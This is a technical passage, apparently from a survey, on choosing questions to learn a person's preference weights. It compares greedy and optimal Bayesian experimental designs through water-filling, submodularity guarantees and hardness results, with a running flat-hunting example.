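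*Electromagnetic Twin* (2026) applies this procedure to radio measurements, choosing the next place to measure from a fixed list. Some places matter more than others, so it weights the errors with a matrix A, and the fall in tr(AΣ′) is uᵀΣAΣu / (σ² + uᵀΣu). *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) also scores a pool of candidates and updates its matrix after each choice, but it scores them by the determinant instead of the trace. It uses the questions to align an AI model with several objectives.

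Scoring every pair is slow when each score requires simulation, as it does for comparison questions. Nadagouda and colleagues first construct the ideal pair and then look for a real pair like it. They rank real pairs by an estimate of how much information each would lose relative to the ideal, and compute the exact gain only for the most promising. They don't match each item to its nearest neighbour separately, because the difference between the two neighbours may point in a very different direction. On a simulated catalogue of 100 items with ten features, their method did as well as scoring every pair and took less time, while a method based on neighbours of the individual items stopped improving. For text summaries described by 128 numbers, the estimate took too much computation, so they used a cruder measure of distance from the ideal pair. This came close to full scoring for the one user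 they tested.

### From a direction to a question a person can answer

A person can't answer a question about a vector such as (0.71, 0.71), but Toubia, Simester and Hauser (2002), in *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, show how to turn a direction into a pair of products. The respondent sees two profiles side by side, such as two versions of an instant camera, and rates how strongly she prefers one of them. The query direction is the left profile's features minus the right one's. Their agent keeps the set of all weights that fit the answers so far, rather than a Gaussian belief. It approximates that set by an ellipsoid and asks about its longest axis.

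Most product features are either present or absent, so each entry of the vector can only be 1, −1 or 0. Toubia and colleagues choose the allowed vector closest to parallel with the longest axis. They also limit how many features differ, citing advice from Sawtooth Software, which makes survey programs, that most respondents can handle three. Before the first question, their set is symmetric and has no longest axis, so they start with the feature levels that earlier respondents have seen least often.

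Limiting a question to three features can reduce how much its answer lowers the trace. For ten weights, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with every other, and with σ² = 1, the principal direction involves all ten features equally, and asking about it lowers the trace from 10 to 5.35. A question of the same length about three features lowers it to 6.92, and one about a single feature to 8.38. But flats that differ in ten ways are hard to compare, and if that difficulty makes the error variance more than about 4.3 times as large, the three-feature question lowers the trace more. Braun and colleagues similarly limited each measurement to at most five of ten components, and found that the error grew only modestly.

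For the flat-hunter, the first question could show two flats at the same rent, one of them 0.71 steps brighter and quieter, and ask how much more rent for that flat would make her indifferent between them. The second could set a bright, noisy flat against a dark, quiet one. If she can't name a sum, she could give a numerical answer with a slider. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) let people use a slider to show how much they prefer one robot's path to another. In a driving simulation that Bıyık describes, the match between learned and true weights after 20 questions was 0.86 with slider answers and 0.77 with answers that allowed only a preference or a tie. However, the simulated people were equally noisy in both formats, and a real person may well place a slider less reliably than she picks a favourite.

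## When is asking the best next question also the best plan?

With two questions for the flat-hunter, the greedy agent ends with a trace of 1.33. An agent that chooses the two questions together can end with 1.25. Its first question reduces the trace less than the greedy agent's does, but its second question then reduces it by more.

### Planning without the answers

Huan and colleagues call feedback the hallmark of sequential design, since the experimenter sees each result before choosing the next experiment. In the flat-hunter's interview, feedback is worth nothing to the agent, because Σ′ is the same for every reply. The mean and the expectation therefore both drop out of the recursion that defines the best plan:

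J(T, Σ) = tr Σ

J(t, Σ) = the minimum over u of J(t + 1, Σ − Σu uᵀΣ / (σ² + uᵀΣu)).

Liu and colleagues describe this as deterministic dynamic programming. The agent searches over lists of questions instead of trees of questions and replies. This simplification is unusual. In *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information*, Kreidl (2025) studies controllers that choose their own measurements, such as a doctor deciding between a test and a treatment. Kreidl uses small examples because the full computation is typically prohibitive.

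The flat-hunter's two-question problem is small enough to solve by hand. Nothing follows the last question, so the agent should choose it greedily, which gives J(1, Σ) = tr Σ − λ₁²/(σ² + λ₁). That leaves only the first question to decide. The table shows the results of turning it step by step away from the upward diagonal, with the best possible second question each time.

| First question (light, quiet) | Angle from upward diagonal | Trace after one question | Trace after two |
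|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0° | 1.83 | 1.33 |
| (0.87, 0.50) | 15° | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| (0.98, 0.20) | 33° | 2.29 | 1.25 |
| (1, 0) | 45° | 2.75 | 1.26 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 90° | 5.50 | 1.33 |

The best two-question plan starts with a question about a flat that is almost a full step brighter and a fifth of a step quieter. This leaves a variance of 1.67 along the new principal direction, (0.20, 0.98), and 0.625 at right angles to it. The second question is about that principal direction and reduces the variance there to 0.625 as well, so the ellipse becomes a circle. After one question, the total variance is well above the greedy plan's, at 2.29 against 1.83. After two, this plan is slightly better, with a root-mean-square error of €11.18 instead of €11.55.

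### Levelling the precision

The precision matrix makes it easier to see why no plan gets below 1.25. A question u of length one adds uuᵀ/σ² to this matrix. The trace of uuᵀ is the squared length of u, so each question adds exactly 1/σ² to the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues. The agent can only choose how to distribute that amount among the eigenvalues.

Before the interview, the eigenvalues of the precision are 1/λ₁, 1/λ₂ and so on, with the least-known direction lowest. Call them h₁, h₂, … after the interview. Listed in order of size, none can be lower than it was at the start, because adding uuᵀ never reduces a precision. The final trace is 1/h₁ + 1/h₂ + …, and the agent wants this sum to be as small as possible. If it moves a small amount ε of precision from a direction at height k to one at a lower height h, the sum changes by about ε/k² − ε/h², which is negative. It should therefore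 raise the lowest direction until it is level with the next, raise those two together until they meet the third, and continue until T/σ² is used up. The result is

hᵢ = max(1/λᵢ, μ), where μ makes the amounts added sum to T/σ².

Engineers call this water-filling, because water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor settles the same way, and they call μ the water level.

The flat-hunter's precisions start at 0.2 for the upward diagonal and 1 for the downward one. Two questions add 2, so the water level is (0.2 + 1 + 2)/2 = 1.6 and the trace is 2/1.6 = 1.25. Reaching that level requires adding 1.4 to the upward diagonal and 0.6 to the downward one. The greedy agent gives each diagonal one whole question and ends with precisions of 1.2 and 2, which give the trace of 1.33.

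The values 1.4 and 0.6 form a fractional design if we treat them as numbers of questions, and rounding them to whole numbers gives the greedy plan. *Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design for Linear Models* (Chaloner, 1984) discusses when such rounding is optimal. But an agent that can choose any direction doesn't need to round, because questions at an angle to both diagonals add some precision along each.

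### Finding questions that reach the level

The Schur-Horn theorem shows that suitable questions exist. If the T questions are the columns of a matrix U, together they add UUᵀ/σ² to the precision. The T-by-T matrix UᵀU contains the dot products between questions, with their squared lengths on the diagonal, and has the same non-zero eigenvalues as UUᵀ. So the agent needs a symmetric T-by-T matrix with ones on its diagonal and the desired amounts as its eigenvalues, with zeros for any remaining eigenvalues.

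According to the theorem, such a matrix exists exactly when the eigenvalues majorise the diagonal entries, meaning that both lists have the same sum and, for every k, the k largest eigenvalues add up to at least as much as the k largest diagonal entries. Here the diagonal entries are all one and the eigenvalues sum to T. The k largest of T numbers with sum T always add up to at least k, so the condition holds. The agent can therefore distribute T units of precision in any way across at most T directions.

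For the flat-hunter, the matrix with ones on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere has eigenvalues 1.4 and 0.6. The two questions must therefore have a dot product of 0.4, so the angle between them is 66°.

The agent can construct the questions with a series of rotations. It starts with one vector along each eigenvector, whose squared length is the amount that direction should receive, and adds zero vectors to make T in all. As long as some vector is too long, another, b, is too short. Replacing the long one, a, and b by

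a cos φ + b sin φ and b cos φ − a sin φ

leaves aaᵀ + bbᵀ unchanged. As φ goes from 0° to 90°, the two vectors exchange lengths, so at some angle one of them has length exactly one. The agent keeps that vector and repeats the step with another pair. At most T − 1 rotations are needed. For the flat-hunter, a single rotation by 45° gives (0.98, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.98), up to a change of sign that doesn't affect what a question reveals.

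There are often many solutions. Cahill, Fickus and colleagues (2011), in *Constructing finite frames of a given spectrum and set of lengths*, give a method for constructing all of them using only arithmetic, square roots and matrix multiplication. They also report that when all directions should receive the same amount, the solutions for d weights and T questions, with T greater than d, have (d − 1)(T − d − 1) degrees of freedom, not counting rotations of the whole set. With ten equally uncertain weights and 15 questions, that is 36. An agent could use this freedom to look for questions that people find easy to answer.

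If the agent has T questions and more than T directions have precision below the water level, it can't raise them all to that level. The best it can do is equalise the precision of the T directions it knows least about. With a single question, it asks about the principal direction, which is also the greedy choice.

### How much the greedy policy loses

The greedy policy can also fall short when the prior favours no direction. Let two weights have independent prior variances of 1, with σ² = 1, and let the agent ask three questions. Both precisions start at 1, and the questions add three units in total. The best plan uses three directions 60° apart, which splits the units evenly and raises both precisions to 2.5, for a trace of 0.800. The greedy agent asks about one feature, then the other, then the first again, so its precisions are 3 and 2 and its trace is 0.833. After one question, the trace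 is 1.5 under either policy, since every first question is equally good. After two, the greedy agent has the lower trace, 1.00 against 1.07, and it falls behind only on the third.

For the flat-hunter, the gap depends on how many questions there are.

| Questions | Greedy trace | Best trace | Greedy excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.833 | 1.833 | none |
| 2 | 1.333 | 1.250 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 0.955 | 0.952 | 0.2% |
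| 4 | 0.788 | 0.769 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.359 | 0.357 | 0.5% |

The excess is larger after an even number of questions because the greedy agent has split them equally between the diagonals, whose precisions then differ by 0.8. After an odd number of questions greater than one, the precisions differ by only 0.2.

The losses are of a similar size with more weights. For example, ten weights with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between any two have a variance of 5.5 along one direction and 0.5 along the nine others. With σ² = 1 and five questions, the greedy method gives a trace of 4.46 and the best plan gives 4.40. For ten questions the traces are 3.63 and 3.55, and for twenty they are 2.65 and 2.62.

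In fact, the greedy trace can never exceed the best one by more than an eighth under these assumptions. Measure precision in units of 1/σ², so that each question adds one unit, and look at the directions that the best plan raises. The greedy agent always adds to the lowest direction, so its final precisions there differ by at most one. The smallest of them, a, is at least one. If it were less, that direction would never have had a question and no other could have had two, which would make fewer questions than directions to raise. The greedy agent and the best plan add the same total, so the ratio of their traces over these directions is the average of the greedy precisions times the average of their reciprocals. For numbers between a and a + 1, that product is at most

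1 + 1/(4a(a + 1)),

which is 9/8 when a = 1. The remaining directions contribute equally to both traces and only bring the ratio closer to one. The bound is tight, since with two weights, no prior information and three questions, the greedy trace is 1.5 and the best is 1.33. As the interview gets longer, a grows, and the possible loss shrinks roughly with the square of the number of questions per direction.

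### When greedy is optimal

Liu and colleagues asked the same question about information gain. They studied a sensor that compresses a noisy signal into a few numbers, one at a time, and wanted the greatest total gain,

½ log(det Σ / det Σ′),

where det is the determinant. One of their examples has the flat-hunter's prior covariance and noise. The greedy policy gains ½ log 12, or 1.79 bits, and the best plan gains ½ log 12.8, or 1.84 bits. They found the best plan by calculus, and it consists of the same two oblique questions that minimise the trace. For two weights, this has to be so. The trace of a two-by-two covariance matrix is the trace of the precision divided by its determinant, and every plan with two questions of length one ends with a precision trace of 3.2. The plan with the largest determinant therefore has the smallest covariance trace.

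To find out when the greedy policy is optimal in general, they compared its gain with that of the best plan and that of the water-filling solution to an easier problem, which limits the length of the questions only on average. The best plan gains at least as much as the greedy policy and at most as much as the water-filling solution. So the greedy policy is optimal if it gains as much as the water-filling solution.

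Liu and colleagues first show that greedy is optimal when the agent may ask only about eigenvectors of the prior covariance and the menu includes every eigenvector that water-filling would raise. They picture the questions as equal blocks stacked in columns whose floors are at the heights 1/λᵢ. The greedy policy puts each block on the lowest column. In both the greedy and the optimal arrangement, every column that receives a block ends less than one block away from the water level, and the two arrangements have the same set of final heights.

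The result also holds for the trace, and a shorter proof covers both criteria. A block placed at height h, measured in units of 1/σ², lowers the trace by σ²(1/h − 1/(h + 1)) and increases the information by ½ log((h + 1)/h). Both amounts shrink as h grows, and neither depends on the other columns. The blocks in each column therefore come in decreasing order of value, so by always taking the most valuable block available, the greedy agent collects the T most valuable blocks overall. If the flat-hunter will answer only questions about comfort overall or about light against quiet, no two-question plan beats 1.33.

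The second result allows any direction of length at most one. Let r be the number of directions that water-filling raises. Greedy is optimal if

1/λₖ₊₁ − 1/λₖ = nₖ/σ² for k = 1, …, r − 1, where each nₖ is a whole number,

and if r divides T − (n₁ + 2n₂ + … + (r − 1)nᵣ₋₁) exactly. (The paper prints the difference with the opposite sign, which can't be intended because the eigenvalues are in decreasing order.) The first condition lets the greedy agent bring the columns level using whole blocks. The sum in brackets is the number of blocks this takes, and the second condition ensures that the remaining blocks form complete layers on top.

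The flat-hunter's gap is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which isn't a whole number, so greedy isn't optimal for two or more questions. With prior variances of 1 and 0.5, the gap would be 2 − 1 = 1, and greedy would be optimal for any odd number of questions. If all d directions are equally uncertain, the gaps are zero, and greedy is optimal when the number of questions T is a multiple of d or less than d. Greedy is also optimal when one direction is so uncertain that the best plan is to ask only about that one. If the variance along the downward diagonal were 0.1, that would be the best plan for up to nine questions.

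These conditions carry over to the trace because water-filling is the best solution for both the trace and the determinant. In *A generalized Schur-Horn theorem and optimal frame completions*, Fickus, Marks and Poteet (2014) start with a given matrix, here the prior precision, and add vectors of given lengths, here the questions. They prove that one reachable list of eigenvalues h₁, h₂, … is majorised by every other, meaning it is the most level, and they compute it by water-filling. This list has the smallest sum f(h₁) + f(h₂) + … for any convex function f. Choosing f(h) = 1/h gives the trace of the posterior covariance, and f(h) = −log h gives the log of its determinant. The same list also makes the lowest precision as high as possible, so a plan that reaches it is optimal by the A-, D- and E-criteria.

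Massey, Ruiz and Stojanoff studied the same problem for mean squared error and other convex criteria in *Optimal completions of a frame* (2012). In all their numerical examples, the best eigenvalues were the same whichever criterion they used, but they could only conjecture that this held in general. *Optimal frame completions with prescribed norms for majorization* (2013) proved it.

When the conditions of Liu and colleagues hold, the greedy policy ends with every raised direction exactly at the water level, so it also minimises the trace. The conditions are also necessary for the trace, because only the level list minimises the sum of 1/h, and the greedy agent can reach that list only by stacking whole blocks to exactly the water level.

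Liu and colleagues call their conditions quite restrictive, which they are if the greedy policy has to be exactly optimal. The conditions matter much less if the agent can accept a loss of a few per cent. Simulations in *Greedy Adaptive Linear Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* (Liu, Chong and Scharf, 2014) show that the greedy policy can be quite close to optimal when each measurement yields one number and the noise is white, meaning equally strong in all directions and independent from one measurement to the next.

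The greedy policy can do much worse when one measurement yields several numbers. In another example from the 2012 paper, two weights each have a prior variance of 16, and the agent may ask two questions. Each question can get either a precise answer about one weight or a rougher answer about both. The greedy agent chooses the rough option first, because it lowers the trace from 32 to 6.4, while a precise answer lowers it only to 16.9. The rough option is also the better second choice, and the agent ends with a trace of 3.56. Getting a precise answer about each weight in turn would have lowered the trace to 1.88. Liu and colleagues show that, as the prior becomes vaguer and the rough option changes with it, the volume of the greedy policy's uncertainty ellipse can exceed that of this alternating plan by any factor.

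### When the interview may end early

The best plan depends on T, and a person may stop before answering all T questions. If the flat-hunter leaves after one question, the trace is 1.83 for the greedy agent and 2.29 for the agent with the oblique plan. The greedy agent's trace is lower on average if the chance that she leaves after the first question is above about 15%.

The same consideration applies if uncertainty matters throughout the interview, as when a service makes recommendations after every answer. *Sensor Scheduling for Linear Systems* (2021) adds up the trace over all time steps, not just the last. For the flat-hunter, the traces after one and two questions sum to 3.17 under the greedy policy and 3.54 under the oblique plan, and no plan improves on the greedy sum by more than 0.1%. The paper deals with a system that changes over time and a limited set of sensors. It first finds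 an ideal sequence of covariance matrices by allowing mixtures of sensors, then at each step picks the real sensor that brings the covariance closest to the ideal.

If the best plan raises r directions, an agent that knows T can ask greedily until r questions remain and still reach the optimum. At that point, none of these directions is above the final water level, because the greedy agent never raises a direction more than one block above the lowest, and the r remaining questions raise the average by one block. By the Schur-Horn theorem, those questions can then fill the remaining gaps exactly. In a ten-question interview, the agent would ask the flat-hunter four questions about comfort overall and four about light against quiet, then the two oblique questions. If she left before the ninth question, the agent would have done as well as the greedy policy.

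## How badly can greedy selection do on a fixed list of questions?

An agent that can ask about any direction loses at most an eighth by choosing greedily. Most agents have to pick from a list, such as pairs of flats on the market or films in an archive. With a fixed list, the greedy policy can leave many times more uncertainty than the best set of questions, although in tests it rarely does.

### Why the best set is hard to find

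In the linear-Gaussian model the agent can choose all its questions in advance, so it needs to find the k questions on the list that together leave the smallest trace. A list of 50 questions contains about ten billion sets of ten. *Strong Formulations and Algorithms for Regularized A-optimal Design* (Li, 2025) proves that the problem is NP-hard even when the weights are uncorrelated and have the same prior variance. No known method always finds the best set in time polynomial in the length of the list, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

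The proof starts from the hard problem of deciding whether a graph contains k points with no lines between them. It turns each point into a question, making all the questions the same length and any two of them perpendicular unless a line joins their points. A set of k such questions leaves the smallest possible trace exactly when they are all perpendicular. An agent that could always find the best set could therefore solve the graph problem too.

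The greedy agent doesn't search through sets. To choose ten questions out of 50, it computes at most 500 scores.

### The 63% guarantee

Greedy selection comes with a guarantee if the questions have diminishing returns, meaning that no question lowers the trace by more after other questions than before them. Suppose the best k questions would lower the trace by R in total, and the greedy agent has so far lowered it by r. If it now asked all k of those questions, its total reduction would be at least R. Under diminishing returns, the amounts that each of the k questions would remove if asked next therefore add up to at least R − r, so at least one of them would remove at least (R − r)/k. The greedy agent picks the question that removes the most, so its next question also removes at least (R − r)/k.

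Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ times R, which is less than R/e, or about 37% of R. So the greedy agent achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction, and at least 75% if it asks only two questions. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved this in 1978. According to *Batch greedy maximization of non-submodular functions* (Jagalur-Mohan and Marzouk, 2020), no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on the 63% guarantee for every problem with diminishing returns.

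Jagalur-Mohan and Marzouk prove that information gain has the property in any model where the answers are independent of one another once θ is known, whether or not the beliefs are Gaussian. An agent that picks questions greedily by information gain can therefore rely on the 63% guarantee in these models.

### Why the trace doesn't qualify

The trace lacks diminishing returns, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose the weights on light and quiet are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1. For simplicity, assume the person answers exactly. A question about quiet alone, u = (0, 1), lowers the trace from 5 to 4.

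Now suppose the agent first asks about quiet and light together, u = (1, 1). It learns the sum of the two weights but not the individual weights. The new covariance matrix has rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.8, 0.8), with a trace of 1.6. Asking about quiet next lowers the trace by 1.6 instead of 1, because the agent can subtract the weight on quiet from the sum to get the weight on light.

The effect is larger when answers are exact, but it also occurs when they are noisy. With σ² = 1, the question about quiet lowers the trace by 0.50 if it comes first and by 0.62 if it comes second. Its information gain falls from 0.50 bits to 0.44, as it must under diminishing returns.

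### Guarantees for returns that nearly diminish

*Approximate Supermodularity Bounds for Experimental Design* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2017) measures how far the trace departs from the property. It calls a cost function α-supermodular if a question asked early always lowers the cost by at least α times as much as it would if asked later. For the question about quiet with exact answers, the ratio of the early reduction to the later one is 1/1.6, or 0.625. The proof of the 63% guarantee still works if each step closes α/k of the gap instead of 1/k, and the greedy agent then achieves at least 1 − e^(−α) of the best reduction. If the agent asks k/α questions instead of k, it is again guaranteed 63% of what the best k would achieve.

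To use this, the agent needs a value for α. When the weights are independent and each has prior variance σ_θ², Chamon and Ribeiro show that

α ≥ 1 / (1 + 2kσ_θ²γ),

where γ is the signal-to-noise ratio of the most informative question, or its squared length divided by σ². Take five questions of length one and a prior variance of 1. If the answers are very noisy, with σ² = 100, then γ = 0.01, α is at least 0.91, and the guarantee is 60%. If σ² = 1, then α is at least 1/11 and the guarantee is only 8.7%. So the bound is good when each answer is nearly worthless. At σ² = 100, one answer reduces the variance in its direction by just 1%.

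*Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* (Harshaw, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) gives a better bound by comparing groups of questions instead of single ones. For each group, we add up the variance that each question would remove if it were asked next, then divide by the variance that the whole group would remove. The submodularity ratio, ρ, is the smallest result over all groups. In the example with exact answers, the question about both features removes 3.4 and the question about quiet removes 1, while together they remove 5, so the ratio for this group is 4.4/5 = 0.88. The greedy agent achieves at least 1 − e^(−ρ) of the best possible reduction.

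Their bound on ρ has a short proof. If the current covariance is C, a group of questions u₁, u₂, … lowers the trace by at most (‖Cu₁‖² + ‖Cu₂‖² + …)/σ². Each question alone lowers it by ‖Cu‖²/(σ² + uᵀCu). Let s be the length of the longest question and λ₁ the largest eigenvalue of the prior covariance. Then uᵀCu is never more than s²λ₁, and so

ρ ≥ σ² / (σ² + s²λ₁).

This doesn't depend on how many questions the agent asks or how long the list is, and it allows any Gaussian prior.

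An earlier bound, from *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (Bian, Buhmann and colleagues, 2017), does depend on the list. It combines ρ with a second number, the curvature c, which measures how much the value of a question can shrink after others have been chosen. The guarantee is (1 − e^(−cρ))/c. Some functions meet it exactly, so nobody can improve it using ρ and c alone. But the paper's estimates of ρ and c for the trace involve the spectral norm of the matrix of all the listed questions, which gets larger as the list gets longer.

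The table compares the guarantees for choosing five questions from a list of 100. The questions have length one and are spread evenly over ten independent weights, each with prior variance 1. Each entry is the share of the best possible reduction that the greedy agent is guaranteed to achieve.

| Answer noise σ² | Bian and colleagues | Chamon and Ribeiro | Harshaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
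| 100 | 8.7% | 59.7% | 62.8% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 39.3% | 59.7% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 8.7% | 39.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.7% |

The gap widens if the agent may repeat questions. Bian and colleagues' analysis then requires listing every question k times, which increases the norm. In one setting with 40 repeatable questions and equally strong signal and noise, Chamon and Ribeiro guarantee 10% of the best reduction and calculate that the earlier bound would guarantee 0.00025%.

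Harshaw and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can do better than 1 − e^(−ρ) for every function with submodularity ratio ρ. A better guarantee for the trace remains possible, because the trace is only one of these functions.

They also let each question carry its own penalty, such as the time it takes to answer. A question about a flat's light may take a few seconds, and one about a trade-off between rent and commuting may take a minute. If the agent subtracts the penalty from each reduction and picks greedily, one question with a large penalty can provide much of the reduction that several questions with small penalties would have given. Their algorithm avoids this by giving the reduction less weight at first and more as the interview goes on. For the questions it picks, the reduction minus the total penalty is at least 1 − e^(−ρ) times the best set's reduction, minus the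 best set's total penalty.

### How greedy selection does in tests

Greedy selection usually does far better than any of these guarantees. For the flat-hunter, the bound of Harshaw and colleagues is ρ ≥ 1/6, which guarantees 15% of the best reduction. With two questions in any direction, greedy selection achieves 98% of the best reduction for her.

Bian and colleagues tested greedy selection on 14 entries from a Boston housing data set, few enough to check every subset, and found it near-optimal for every subset size. The submodularity ratio along the greedy agent's path was close to one, much higher than their worst-case bound. On larger simulated problems, greedy selection did at least as well as a standard method based on semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation, and was usually more than a hundred times faster. With 250 candidates and 120 features, greedy selection took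 11 seconds, while the other method took more than an hour.

Chamon and Ribeiro simulated lists of 200 random questions about 20 weights. Greedy selection compared well with convex optimisation when the answers were noisy. When the answers were precise, every method, including random selection, left a similar trace. They conclude that careful selection matters most when answers are noisy, which is also when their guarantee is strongest.

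They then designed a survey for new users of a film recommender, using EachMovie ratings of 1,620 films, with 9,000 users to learn from and 3,000 to test on. The model predicts a new user's ratings as a weighted sum of the earlier users' ratings, so θ has one weight for each earlier user. The agent chooses which films the new user rates. When it chose films greedily by the trace, the mean absolute error of the predictions was 2.3 with ten films and below 1.8 with 35 or more. When it chose at random, the error stayed between 2.8 and 3.3 for ten to 50 films. After 100 ratings, the agent misidentified a user's favourite genre about 25% of the time with greedy selection and over 45% of the time with random selection.

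The theory does little to explain this success, because the prior variance was 100 and each film had ratings from up to 9,000 users, so the lower bound on α would be close to zero for any plausible amount of noise. The test also compared greedy selection only with random selection, so it doesn't show that the greedy list was close to the best one. Li ran a similar test on another collection of film ratings, averaging over 15 random subsets, and greedy selection by the trace again predicted better than random selection overall.

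### What remains can still be too much

A guarantee about the reduction bounds how much uncertainty the agent removes, but the agent has to make its recommendation to the person under the uncertainty that remains. Suppose the trace starts at 100, the best questions bring it down to 1, and the greedy ones bring it down to 10. The greedy agent has achieved 91% of the best reduction but left ten times as much variance.

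The example from Liu and colleagues shows this on a small scale. With two weights of prior variance 16, the greedy agent ended with a trace of 3.56 and the alternating plan with 1.88. The rough option is a combined question that yields a separate number for each weight at half strength. It adds a quarter to the precision of each weight, while a precise answer adds 1 to the precision of one.

The trace has diminishing returns here, so a failure of diminishing returns can't explain the greedy agent's shortfall. No answer creates a correlation between the two weights, and each addition to a weight's precision lowers its variance by less than the one before. The 75% guarantee for two questions therefore applies, and the greedy agent achieves 94% of the best reduction. It still leaves 1.9 times as much variance as the alternating plan.

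Greedy selection can leave arbitrarily many times as much variance as the best choice of questions. If the prior variances are 10,000 and the combined question works at a tenth of full strength, the greedy agent still chooses it twice and ends with a trace of 99.5, while asking about each feature in turn would leave 2.0. The greedy agent therefore achieves 99.5% of the best possible reduction in the trace but leaves about 50 times as much variance as the best choice.

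Mussmann (2026), in *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning*, bounds the remaining trace directly, for questions with one-number answers. The bound depends on one quantity,

h_max = the largest value of uᵀΣu/σ² on the list,

where Σ is the prior covariance. This is how many times larger the agent's prior uncertainty about an answer can be than the noise in it. The greedy trace is then at most h_max + 1.58 times the best trace. To prove this, Mussmann looks at the reciprocal of the trace instead of the reduction. The reciprocal has a submodularity ratio of at least 1/(1 + h_max), and a greedy agent that gets, say, half of the best reciprocal has exactly twice the best trace.

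For the flat-hunter, h_max is 5 when questions have length at most one, so greedy selection from any list of such questions leaves at most 6.6 times the best trace. Mussmann also simulated a list of 1,000 random questions about 20 features. After about ten questions, Chamon and Ribeiro's guarantee no longer gave any bound on the remaining trace, and the guarantee from Bian and colleagues gave none even for the first question.

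A list of eight questions about four features shows that the dependence on h_max is real. The prior variances are 1, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.47. Four of the questions each ask about a single feature, with a ratio of prior uncertainty to noise of 4. The other four mix all the features with different signs, and their ratio is h. The best single-feature question lowers the trace by 0.80, while a mixed question can't lower it by more than 0.71, however large h is. The greedy agent therefore starts with a single-feature question, and at every later step another single-feature question lowers the trace slightly more than a mixed one would. After four questions the trace is 0.57.

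The four mixed questions help much only if the agent asks all of them, because it needs all four to separate the weights. With h = 10 they leave a trace of 0.26, and the trace from greedy selection is 2.2 times as large. With h = 100 it is 20 times as large, and with h = 1,000 it is 200 times as large. Chamon and Ribeiro expect any reasonable set to do well when answers are precise, and this example is an exception. But h = 1,000 means that the agent's initial uncertainty about an answer is over 30 times the typical error, and few people know their own tastes that precisely. A value of h = 10 is more plausible, and the greedy trace is then about twice the best.

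Mussmann presents this as the first guarantee on the remaining trace, but Li had proved one a year earlier for independent weights with equal prior variances and fewer questions than features. In that setting, with d features and k questions, greedy selection leaves at most (d − 1)/(d − k) times the smallest possible trace. For ten features, that is about 1.3 times for three questions and 1.8 times for five. The bound holds because even the best k questions leave at least d − k directions at their full prior variance, while one greedy question leaves at most d − 1. This argument doesn't use the later questions, so the same bound would hold if the agent chose all but the first at random. The bound therefore reflects how little a short interview can achieve more than how well greedy selection works.

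### Other ways to choose the set

Greedy selection has several alternatives, most with guarantees on the remaining trace. Volume sampling picks a set at random with probability proportional to a determinant, which favours sets whose questions point in very different directions. Li reports that its trace is guaranteed to be at most (n − d + 1)/(k − d + 1) times the best possible when choosing k questions from a list of n about d features, with k at least d. Li proves the same factor for backward greedy selection, which starts with the whole list and repeatedly drops the question whose removal raises the trace least. The factor is 8.3 for 20 questions from a list of 100 about ten features, but it is far too large to be useful for a market with half a million pairs of flats.

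Convex relaxation with rounding starts from an approximate design in which no question counts more than once, and uses its fractions to pick whole questions, often at random. If the list is long and k is less than d, the fractions can be badly misleading. Suppose ten features each have prior variance 100, and the agent may ask about five of them once each with σ² = 1. Half a question about every feature would leave a trace of 19.6, but five whole questions leave 505, because no question covers the other five features. Li shows that this gap can grow without limit as the prior gets vaguer, and corrects the relaxation by using the fact that k whole questions can inform the agent about at most k directions. This keeps the gap below (d − 1)/(d − k).

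Local search starts with a set of questions and swaps questions in and out as long as this lowers the trace. In Li's tests, it beat forward and backward greedy selection more often than not, and all three beat volume sampling. On the largest list, with 1,000 candidates, local search took much longer than greedy selection and ended with almost the same trace.

Li also built an exact method from the corrected relaxation. It found the best five of 1,000 candidates with 90 features in about three minutes, and the best ten of 100 with 80 features in seven seconds. Choosing ten of 100 with only 20 features was harder, and after an hour the method still hadn't proved that its set was the best. Across all these tests, which chose five or ten candidates, the better of the two greedy lists was never more than 2.45% from the optimum. NP-hardness is therefore less of an obstacle than it sounds, because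 as long as the answers don't affect Σ′, an agent can compute its list before the interview and can often find out how far the greedy list is from the optimum.

For problems without a prior, the best possible factor is not yet known. Bansal and Xu (2026) report in *Hardness of A/E-Design under Partition Constraints* that when the number of questions equals the number of features, d, the best known guarantee for the trace is a factor of d. For D-optimality, measured by the d-th root of the determinant, it is e (about 2.7) for any number of features. In 2025, Lap Chi Lau, Robert Wang and Hong Zhou derived the known bounds with a single technique, interlacing polynomials, which tracks how the eigenvalues can move as questions are added.

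Bansal and Xu show that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a trace even roughly close to the best possible if the list comes in groups and the agent must take a fixed number from each, as in a questionnaire with one question per topic. They encode a matching puzzle in which the solver must select triples that cover every element exactly once. Each triple becomes a group of two questions, one for selecting it and one for leaving it out. If the puzzle has a solution, some questionnaire has a trace of at most 2dR², and if it has none, every questionnaire has a trace of at least R⁴, where R sets the lengths of the questions. Since R can be very large, an efficient algorithm with even a very weak guarantee could tell whether the puzzle has a solution, which would imply P = NP. Efficient algorithms with reasonable guarantees do exist for D-optimality.

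This result concerns the classical trace, which has no prior. A prior limits how badly greedy selection can do. If no question has a ratio of prior uncertainty to noise above h_max, then k questions can multiply the precision in any direction by at most 1 + k·h_max. Even asking nothing therefore leaves a trace at most 1 + k·h_max times the best achievable with k questions. With h_max = 5 and ten questions, that factor is 51, which is poor but far below the enormous ratios in the proof.

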